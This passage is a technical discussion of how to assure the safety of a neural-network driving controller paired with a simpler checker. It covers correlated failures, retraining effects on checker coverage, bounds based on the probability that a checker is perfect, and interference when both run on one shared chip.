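| Independently | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| The checker misses one in ten of the obstacles that defeat the network | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |

In the bottom row, the checker's misses all coincide with network failures, so the pair is no safer than the checker alone. Testing the network and the checker separately would give the same results in both rows.

### Situations that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks, when they had separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions would fail at different times. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews how well this works. Airbus flight control systems have used diverse software for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use it. But in experiments such as John Knight and Nancy Leveson's,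 programs that different people had written separately from the same specification sometimes failed together. Using several versions brought a considerable benefit on average, but an assessor can't tell from an average how reliable a particular pair is.

Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, explained the joint failures with models of difficulty. The difficulty θ of a situation is the probability that a program developed for the task would fail in it. If one program fails, the situation is probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. This happens even if the two teams never exchange a word. In the Littlewood–Miller model, the probability that programs A and B both fail is

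p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are their average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the bottom row of the table, the product is only 10⁻⁷ per encounter and the covariance accounts for almost all of the 10⁻⁴.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same kind of development, so any given situation is equally difficult for both. The covariance is then the variance of θ, which can never be negative. Littlewood and Miller allowed for different kinds of development. If fog is hard for the network but easy for a radar-based checker, the covariance can be zero or negative. This is a good reason to build the checker differently from the network, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

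### How often two networks make the same errors

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* reports tests of pairs of small image classifiers on two public collections, one of handwritten letters and one of small colour photographs. The researchers varied whether the two networks had the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times. The table gives the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images.

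| Pair of networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the same | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different architecture and initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Different training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three different | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Training the two networks on separate data reduced the correlation between their errors somewhat, but using different architectures hardly reduced it. In the most diverse pairs, each network misread about 10% of the letters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, which means both networks are wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. When one network is wrong, the other is also wrong about 62% of the time. The correlation was close to 1 for the letters on which the networks were most confident, so disagreement between them gives little warning of a confident error.

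The researchers also penalised each network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty made the pair's combined answer slightly more accurate. A penalty strong enough to push the correlation below 0.3 cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different angles, to imitate different sensors, worked better and gave an average correlation of about 0.25.

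Even a much lower correlation would spoil a safety claim. If each network has a small error probability p and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is approximately

ρp + p²

With p = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.01, the probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁶, 100 times the 10⁻⁸ that independence would give. The correlation has to be about as small as p for the pair to get most of the benefit of independence. Showing that the correlation is that small takes nearly 300 million examples at 95% confidence, about as many as testing the pair directly.

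These were simple tasks with high error rates, and some of the letters may be illegible to anyone. A conventional lidar detector also differs from a camera network much more than these networks differed from each other. The study's correlations therefore can't be used for a car. But the study is good evidence that two networks can't be assumed to fail independently just because they have separate training data and different architectures.

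### When a better network makes the checker worse

The checker's miss rate also depends on which mistakes the network makes, and retraining changes those. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network used sensor data to control the car's steering and pedals. The checker was a conventional program that detected obstacles with lidar and triggered emergency braking.

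The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and had each version drive the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the trips with the checker switched on and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The checker's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, so the second factor in the formula is 1 minus the coverage.

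The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without the checker:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without checker | Coverage | Crashes per km with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

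Training made the network safer on its own, but made the car with the checker less safe at every level of traffic. With twice as many vehicles, the trained network caused 26% fewer crashes, but the share that the checker failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%, so the car with the checker crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the checker used to prevent a crash, and the remaining ones were harder for the checker.

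A team that measured coverage with the second version and reused that measurement for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

Training didn't always have this effect. With the checker on, the fifth version was safer than the first at every level of traffic. The car was also extremely immature, crashing every few kilometres, and the simulation left out crashes caused by false braking. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and don't estimate how common it is in real cars.

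The checker's coverage depends on the network it is paired with and can change with the next update. A manufacturer therefore can't measure coverage once and combine it with the failure rate of each new network. A proof that the checker applies its rule correctly remains valid after the network is retrained, but the miss rate has to be measured again. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether including the checker's alerts in the network's training would make the problem worse. It plausibly would, because the network would learn to avoid the mistakes that the checker catches.

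### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without knowing how the failures coincide. The idea came from assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

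They call a channel "perfect" if it never fails in a safety-critical way, however long it operates. Since nobody can be certain of this, the assessor gives a probability p_B that channel B is imperfect. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. The system is safe if A works or B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
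2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a permanent fact about B and doesn't vary with the situation. A's failure on a difficult demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B contains a fault, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The covariance disappears because the second step already assumes that the failures coincide completely.

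A similar bound holds for a doer and its checker. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for very simple, thoroughly analysed software. If a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its checker has p_B = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the limit of one accident in 100 million hours used in earlier examples. To meet that limit, the network could fail dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours, and someone would have to measure that rate. Aviation guidelines are also cautious about the doer, suggesting that a function needing Level A can consist of a Level A monitor and an operational channel at Level C, which is well above the lowest level.

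The bound is an average over the checkers that a team might have produced, not over trips. Every car in a fleet runs the same checker, so a fault in it could affect every car. With p_B = 10⁻⁴, there is a 0.01% chance that the checker has such a fault and a 99.99% chance that it never misses. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* points to a related use of such a probability in assessing the chance that a system goes through its whole life without a failure.

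### Doubts that apply to both channels

The calculation treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has to estimate them, and the estimates can be linked. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

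With plausible values of C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ cuts p_A × p_B to 10⁻⁸ but leaves the total at about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so C would often set the limit.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives an alternative that avoids C, in which the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This allows a 15% chance that the true value is higher, and puts no limit on how much higher.

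For a doer and checker, Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic. They argue that the two channels are so different in purpose that C is unnecessary, and replace it with a term M₁ for the sensors and mechanisms that both use. If F_A is the network's failure rate, the rate of missed interventions is at most

M₁ + F_A × p_B

Good design can make M₁ small, but even a minor design change can make it large. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel control computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel control computers had failed, so the monitor depended on the system it was monitoring. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms.

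### What the argument says about false interventions

False interventions need their own bound:

M₂ + f × p_B2

M₂ is the rate of false interventions caused by shared sensors and mechanisms. p_B2 is the probability that the checker is imperfect with respect to false interventions, and f is how often it would then make them. The network's failure rate doesn't appear, because a faulty checker can brake at any moment but can miss a danger only when the network creates one.

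This makes the requirement on the checker stricter. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that for missed interventions, a probability of imperfection p_B1 of 10⁻³ is enough for a useful reduction. For false interventions, the corresponding probability p_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if the consequences are serious. Testing can relax this requirement. If tests support a rate f of at most one false stop in 1,000 hours, then p_B2 = 10⁻³ gives one in a million hours, provided M₂ is small. That is a tenth of the earlier example's limit of one false stop in 100,000 hours.

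A checker that works exactly as specified can still intervene at the wrong time if the property it tests is a poor indicator of the fault it is meant to detect. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft was designed to treat any reported roll faster than 40 degrees a second as evidence of a failed data link. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while.

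### Does a checker that needs perception qualify?

Littlewood and Rushby considered extending perfection to cover how well a monitored property represents the real event, but rejected the idea because the match varies with the situation and depends on fallible sensors. They conclude that the match is a matter of "reliability, not perfection". A checker that misses a pedestrian in low sun may detect the same pedestrian an hour later, so the third step of their argument fails for perception.

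A car's checker has to be split into two parts. The rule that compares a distance with a limit may well be perfect, but the measured distance is only reliable to some degree. Let q be the probability that the checker's perception is dangerously wrong, given that the network's proposal is unsafe. The rate of unsafe outcomes is then at most

r × (q + p_B)

With r = 10⁻³ per hour, q = 0.1 and p_B = 10⁻⁴, this is 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Proving the rule correct beyond all doubt would lower it only to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Almost all the risk comes from q, which depends on how often perception errors coincide with the network's failures.

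| Checker | What could be perfect | What remains a matter of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Torque limiter | The comparison with 3 N·m | Whether drivers can always resist a smaller torque |
| Geofence for an aircraft | The boundary test | The reported position |
| Lidar detector with a proved range | Detection of obstacles that meet the proof's conditions | Whether the conditions hold, for example in fog |
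| Neural network | Realistically nothing | Everything |

The argument works best for the torque limiter because its input is a direct measurement. For the lidar detector, q is the probability that the proof's conditions don't hold when the network fails. It could be small in clear weather, but fog can make the network fail and violate the conditions at the same time.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but so rarely that the difference from perfection hardly matters in practice. This helps with very simple channels whose perfection is hard to establish, but not with perception in traffic, where errors are much too common for a channel to count as quasi-perfect.

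### Calculating with the dependence

BMW's safety framework, which Werling and colleagues published in 2025, estimates how often several sensor channels fail together and doesn't require any of them to be perfect. For example, if the three sensors in the two-out-of-three vote described earlier miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, the vote fails in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same figure by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many as the calculation needs.

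The saving depends on the two weaker sensors missing pedestrians independently. If their misses had a correlation of 0.25, as in the digit experiment, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian in about 6 of 10,000 encounters. That is more than 50 times the calculated failure rate, yet a test of 1,000 encounters would more likely than not contain no joint miss.

The framework therefore models known common causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its causes. In the example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, that vehicle's position and angle and the car's own speed affect the distance at which each of the three sensors detects the vehicle. A simulation draws values for the causes, then for the detection distances, and calculates when the car brakes, how fast it hits the other vehicle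 and how likely an injury is.

With illustrative data, 100,000 simulated encounters gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour. This was about seven times the rate for human drivers, which served as the budget for all hazards together. The car's own speed was the main reason. At higher speeds, all three sensors detected the vehicle later and the car needed more distance to stop. The engineers in the example therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. A calculation that treated the three sensors' detection distances as independent would have missed part of this risk.

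Werling and colleagues still assume that complete misses are independent once the known causes have been accounted for. They mention models for the remaining dependence, but the parameters are hard to estimate because such failures are rare. They also assume that the voting and distance rules, being so simple, work as specified. This is close to treating the rules as possibly perfect.

The framework also largely avoids the problem of expiring coverage, because it gives no safety credit to the network that normally drives. The calculation starts from how often traffic blocks the lane and assumes that the car drives on until the supervising channels brake. It therefore uses their miss rate over all such encounters, not just those that defeat the driving network. In the example at the start of this section, one obstacle an hour and an average miss rate of 10⁻⁴ give 10⁻⁴ unsafe outcomes an hour,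 regardless of how the failures coincide. A manufacturer can claim this rate without data on joint failures, but needs such data to claim a lower one.

The manufacturer can retrain the driving network without invalidating this figure, as long as the car doesn't start to meet obstacles more often, at higher speeds or in conditions that are harder for the checker. The method doesn't work for dangers that the network itself creates, such as steering into a car alongside. Traffic data can't show how often the network will do this, so the manufacturer has to measure it for each new version.

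## Can the network and the checker share a chip?

The failure rates calculated so far apply only if the checker delivers its answer on time. That is hard to guarantee on a chip that also runs the network, because the network's software can slow the checker down or overwrite its data. Designers still want the two to share a chip, since a second computer adds cost, weight and power consumption. A very simple checker, such as the torque limiter, can share the network's chip if it has a protected processor with its own memory. A checker that processes lidar scans is much harder to protect, because it usually depends on the same memory as the network.

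### Three kinds of interference

*Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a paper by the programming-tool maker TASKING, reproduces the ISO 26262 definition of freedom from interference. One element is free from interference from another if no failure of the other can cause it to fail. Shared power, sensors and specifications fall outside this definition and belong to the wider independence analysis.

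According to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that sets standards for car software, developers who run software with different ratings together must either build all of it to the highest rating or ensure that the lower-rated parts cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. If they fail to show that on a shared chip, the network's software has to meet ASIL D.

ISO 26262 distinguishes three kinds of interference, according to TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a paper from a maker of programming tools:

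| Kind | How an unrated network could cause it |
|---|---|
| Memory | The network's software writes past the end of its own data and changes the checker's assumed braking from 6 to 60 m/s². The checker now calculates a stopping distance of 7.5 metres instead of 75. |
| Timing and execution | The network's software occupies something the checker needs, such as the memory, and the checker finishes late. |
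| Exchange of information | The network's software sends an old trajectory again, and the checker approves a plan that starts 3 metres behind the car. |

A dangerous trajectory is not interference in this sense, because rejecting it is the checker's job. Interference stops the checker from doing that job.

The standard remedy for the third kind is for the sender to add a counter and a checksum to each message, and for the receiver to check that messages keep arriving. The receiver can then detect repeated, lost and altered messages. According to AUTOSAR, its versions of this protection with a short checksum meet ASIL D only for messages of up to 30 or 42 bytes. A trajectory of 50 points with three 4-byte numbers each takes 600 bytes, so it needs the version with a longer checksum. These measures protect only the link, so they don't detect a bad trajectory sent with a correct checksum.

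### Why a separate core is not enough

Chips for robots and cars combine ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the network's arithmetic. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024) describes one such chip, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, which has eight processor cores and a GPU with 512 simpler ones.

When the checker needs a lidar reading, its core looks first in its cache, a small, fast memory close to the core, and then in any larger cache it shares with other cores. If the reading is in neither, the core sends a request to the memory controller, which fetches the data from main memory. The GPU sends its requests to the same controller, so a checker with its own core still shares its path to main memory with the network.

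A large network's weights do not fit in the caches, so the GPU has to read them repeatedly from main memory. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured the effect on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer for running AI models. A language model with 8 billion parameters read about 15 gigabytes for each word or part of a word, using at least three quarters of the memory's nominal bandwidth. While the model ran, robot programs on the processor cores took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as usual. One of these programs maps nearby obstacles from sensor data, much as a checker's detector would. On a server whose GPU has separate memory, the model did not slow the programs.

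Further measurements suggest that memory is the cause. The average wait for an item from memory rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds while the GPU was reading, although the share of requests that missed the cache hardly changed. One program that could read 30 gigabytes a second by itself got only 6.6. Zhang and Ma think the GPU gets most of the capacity because it can have thousands of requests waiting at once, whereas a core has only a few.

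A driving network may read less data than a language model. But NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Thor boards for robots also share memory between the CPU cores and the GPU, and their memory is no faster than the DGX Spark's.

Interference with timing can also make results wrong. *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2023) describes a test on a Jetson Nano board in which a program worked out a drone's position from recorded camera images. The program had two cores and half of the shared cache to itself. When a small network on the GPU began to estimate the direction of a driver's head 20 times a second, the program's median position error rose from 3 to more than 80 centimetres. For a car in the middle of its lane, that is almost the distance to the lane line. The program still processed over 97% of the images, because the delays mainly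 affected its map-building in the background.

Correct results can also arrive too late. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on the processor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano Super while other programs kept the cores 75% busy, filled half the memory, wrote to disk and used Bluetooth. The device needed a result every 100 milliseconds, but the average time per image rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and 1% of images took more than 165. The classifier's outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would have missed the problem.

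A GPU version of the classifier stayed below 11 milliseconds under the same load. This does not prove that the GPU was better isolated, since the two versions used different software and numerical precision. The other programs also competed for the cores themselves, so the test is weak evidence about a checker with its own core.

### A timing budget at 30 m/s

At 30 m/s, the car travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the checker brakes 100 milliseconds later than its designers planned, a car that should have stopped just short of a lorry hits it at 6 m/s.

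Suppose the checker runs once per lidar scan, every 100 milliseconds. In the tests of the geometric lidar detector described earlier, the longest computing times added up to 48 milliseconds. If a network slows the checker by the factor of 2.5 measured on the DGX Spark, the computation takes 120 milliseconds, longer than the checker's period. With assumed values for the other steps, the worst-case delay is:

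| Step | Checker alone | Beside heavy inference |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next scan that the checker processes | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Find obstacles and apply the distance rule | 48 ms | 120 ms |
| Send the command to the brakes | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Build up braking force | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total delay | 308 ms | 480 ms |
| Distance travelled | 9.2 m | 14.4 m |

The wait doubles because the checker is still busy when the next scan arrives and has to skip it, so 72 milliseconds of extra computation adds 172 milliseconds to the total delay. A designer who tested the checker alone would allow 84.2 metres to stop for a stationary lorry, 9.2 metres for the delay and 75 for braking. With the network running, the car would hit the lorry at about 8 m/s.

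The system's response to a missed deadline also matters. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe several common policies in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. The scheduler can let a late task finish and skip the next one, as in the table, or stop the late task and start the next on time. If every check takes 120 milliseconds, a scheduler that stops late tasks will never let the checker finish. A controller can also repeat its last command when no new one arrives, but a checker that did this would renew an old approval without a new check. The system should treat a missing answer as a rejection, but then a network that regularly delays the checker will cause false braking.

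Designers therefore need an upper limit on the checker's computing time. Such a limit is hard to find because, as Xu and colleagues explain, caches and other features of modern processors make computing times vary widely, with rare but very long delays. The measured factor of 2.5 is not such a limit. If designers can at least show that the checker never misses two cycles in a row, they can add 3 metres to the braking distance for each single miss.

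### Memory protection and hypervisors

The most basic protection is a memory protection unit, a circuit that blocks a program from writing outside its own area. It would stop the network's software from changing 6 m/s² to 60. AUTOSAR warns that some chips build this unit into a processor core, where it controls only that core. Other cores and devices that access memory directly can bypass it. A GPU is one such device, so the designer has to restrict its access separately. Memory protection also doesn't prevent delays, because the GPU can fill the path to memory with permitted requests.

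A hypervisor provides more separation by giving each operating system its own cores, memory and devices. It is a small program that runs directly on the chip. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used one to run a neural network and its checker on a single AMD chip. The network ran under Linux on three cores, while the checker and a simple fallback controller ran on the fourth, under an operating system designed for precise timing. The hypervisor can also divide the cache and reserve memory capacity.

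The task was to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Every 4 milliseconds, the rated side measured the pendulum's position and sent it to Linux, and the network returned a motor command. Every 2 milliseconds, the checker tested whether the fallback could still recover the pendulum and whether Linux had delivered a fresh command. If either test failed, the fallback took over until the pendulum was close to upright again. After a hard push, the network drove the pendulum towards a fall, and the fallback recovered it.

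In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through Linux took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest was only 24 microseconds short of the 4-millisecond limit. The measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation, so they cannot rule out an overrun every 13 seconds or so. But an overrun on the Linux side is not dangerous here, because the checker switches when one occurs. The longest measured times for the rated side's own steps add up to no more than 13 microseconds.

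The pendulum experiments by Nesti and colleagues are good evidence that a hypervisor can keep a small checker running on time alongside an unpredictable operating system, but weak evidence that it could do so in a car, because the network had only 769 parameters and put hardly any load on the memory. They also left out the one-step lookahead needed for the full safety argument, since the pendulum never became unrecoverable within one step.

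The hypervisor itself needs the checker's rating, because an error in it could remove the separation.

### Reserving memory capacity

The next protection limits how much memory traffic the network can cause. The Jetson Nano has a hardware control with 32 levels for slowing the GPU's access to memory. At the strongest level, Bechtel and Yun's position program worked almost as if it were running alone, but the network took 73 milliseconds per image instead of 34. A milder level kept the network at its required 20 images a second. That level, combined with limits on other programs' use of the cache, kept the median position error below 30 centimetres on all five recorded flights.

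The other programs were deliberately hostile. They sent all their requests to one small part of the shared cache, which delayed the position program without using main memory. Without protection, these programs and the network together made the position program lose most of the images. A designer who applies the malicious-doer test therefore has to consider contention in the caches as well as main memory.

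Zhang and Ma found no such control on the DGX Spark, and cutting the GPU from 48 groups of cores to 8 barely helped the other programs. Pausing the network whenever a robot program was running also failed, because the GPU could not stop work it had already accepted. When the network paused between complete passes, the worst-affected program still missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

Their solution was a scheduler that releases the network's work in small pieces, often a layer or a few layers at a time, and learns how much each piece delays the other programs. It kept missed deadlines below a target of 2%, which is a large improvement, but at a 2% miss rate a checker that runs ten times a second would miss a deadline every 5 seconds on average. If the checker's timing depended on the scheduler, the scheduler's roughly 16,000 lines of code would also need the checker's integrity rating.

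Even reserved capacity may be much smaller than it seems. Main memory consists of banks that work in parallel, but one bank needs about 60 nanoseconds between requests for different rows of data. Each request delivers 64 bytes. If all requests happen to need different rows of the same bank, the whole memory delivers only

64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 gigabytes per second

In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) measured a guaranteed memory bandwidth of 1.04 gigabytes per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, compared with a peak of 204.8 gigabytes per second. If the checker moves 10 megabytes in each cycle, the transfer takes about 0.05 milliseconds at peak bandwidth but about 10 milliseconds at the guaranteed bandwidth, and longer if other programs are using the same memory bank. Limiting each core's total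 traffic does not prevent programs from competing for the same bank. Sullivan and colleagues designed a regulator that sets a separate limit for each bank and tested it in a simulated processor.

If the checker also uses the GPU, it competes with the network there too. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, ran pairs of networks on one GPU and counted how often one network's results were late as the other's workload grew. The A100, a large server GPU, can divide both its cores and its memory into fixed partitions. This kept late results close to zero for medium-sized networks, but the largest still had some at high workloads.

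The Jetson boards in the test can reserve GPU cores but not memory. On the Orin Nano, two networks together reached the board's 20-watt power limit, the GPU's clock speed fell to about half, and the isolation failed. On the Orin AGX, which allows 50 watts, two networks with equal numbers of GPU cores were isolated almost as well as on the A100. One network can therefore delay another through the power limit alone. *PairSight* (2026) reports that when designers reserve only GPU cores, networks still share the GPU's main cache, its memory channels and the connections between them.

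### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that acts if a program fails to report in time. It can limit the consequences of a delay, whatever the cause, but it does not prevent the delay. AUTOSAR's "deadline supervision" measures how long a program takes to get from one point in its code to another, but it runs the test only when the program reaches the second point. If the checker hangs in between, the test never runs, so the designer also needs a timer that requires regular reports.

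AUTOSAR lists restarting the chip among the possible responses. A restart is too slow for a moving car unless something else brakes in the meantime. If it took 2 seconds, a car at 108 km/h would travel 60 metres without a checker. A watchdog for a driverless car should therefore trigger a fallback that works without the main chip.

A program can report on time and still be wrong, as with the heartbeat signals described earlier. The position program on the Jetson Nano would probably have passed a watchdog check that only counted images.

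### Safety islands and separate chips

A safety island is a small, highly rated processor that runs safety functions and supervises a powerful chip. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that would act as a watchdog, monitor the use of shared resources and restrict programs that use too much. Highly rated processors of this kind often have two identical cores in lockstep. Both run the same program, one slightly later than the other, and a circuit compares the results. An electrical disturbance that hits both cores therefore affects them at different points in the program and produces different errors, which the comparison reveals. The comparison does not reveal bugs in the program, because they produce the same error on both cores.

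The island can be part of the main chip or a separate piece of silicon in the same package. An island on the main chip can observe more and react almost immediately, but engineers have to adapt it to each design. A separate piece is easier to reuse and less likely to fail together with the main chip, but it has less access to it and reacts more slowly.

An island with its own memory is a good place for a torque limiter, a watchdog or a distance rule, which need very little computing power. It may not have enough to process every lidar scan. If the main chip finds the obstacles and sends only the distances, the island applies a correct rule to data that the network may have delayed or corrupted, so the designer has to protect the obstacle detector too.

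A separate chip with its own memory removes this contention, as the server in Zhang and Ma's comparison shows. NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin car platform already includes a separate microcontroller that meets ASIL D, according to Abella and colleagues. A microcontroller has the same limited computing power as an island, so a lidar detector may need a second, larger processor. The two chips also have to communicate, and the network's chip could still flood a shared link.

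For a driverless car, the extra processor seems worth its cost, because sharing a chip would require the designer to prove a limit on how long an unrated, frequently changing network can delay the checker. The designer would have to do this while possibly knowing little about the chip's memory controller.

### What a chip maker's certificate leaves to the designer

A chip maker usually develops a chip without knowing which car will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a "safety element out of context". According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, a safety manual states the constraints and activities that apply when somebody builds the product into a system. The certificate covers the chip's development and safety mechanisms under those conditions, but not a particular network and checker running together.

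Suppliers' labels for software can be equally narrow. ZVEI calls software "silent" if it does not interfere with other programs' memory, and "implicitly safe" if it also has specified timing properties. A silent library for running networks could still make a checker miss its deadline.

For a device with one QM channel and one ASIL channel, Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference Control of Mixed ASIL Criticalities*, from a chip maker, calls for a dependent-failure analysis that covers every part of the QM channel. The designer of a car with a shared chip has to show that:

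- the design meets every condition in the safety manual, with the protections switched on
- neither the GPU nor any other device can write to the checker's memory
- the checker's worst-case delay, with the network at full load, fits the timing budget
- a late or missing answer from the checker triggers a fallback that still works

Aviation regulators ask for similar evidence. Lesage and colleagues apply two European documents, AMC 20-193 on processors with several cores and AMC 20-152A on electronic hardware, to chips with GPUs. AMC 20-193 defines an interference channel as a property of the platform that may cause interference between programs. Applicants have to identify the shared resources, show that total demand for them never exceeds capacity, and test the measures they take against each relevant channel. In the researchers' model of the Jetson AGX Xavier, the GPU receives commands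 from the processor cores but also sends its own requests to the shared memory, so it is itself a source of interference.

Their paper is an early proposal for how to do the analysis and reports no delays. It also shows that incomplete documentation hinders the analysis, since the researchers could not tell how far NVIDIA had modified the Xavier's processor cores. AMC 20-152A requires applicants to use a bought-in device within the manufacturer's specification, which is hard to show if the specification leaves out the relevant details.

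AMC 20-193 also affects how freely developers can retrain the network. If they have dealt with the interference, for example by robust partitioning, they may verify each program separately. Otherwise they have to test each program together with all the others in the final configuration. Without such partitioning, a new network with twice as many weights could delay the checker more than the old one, even if it drove the car exactly the same way.
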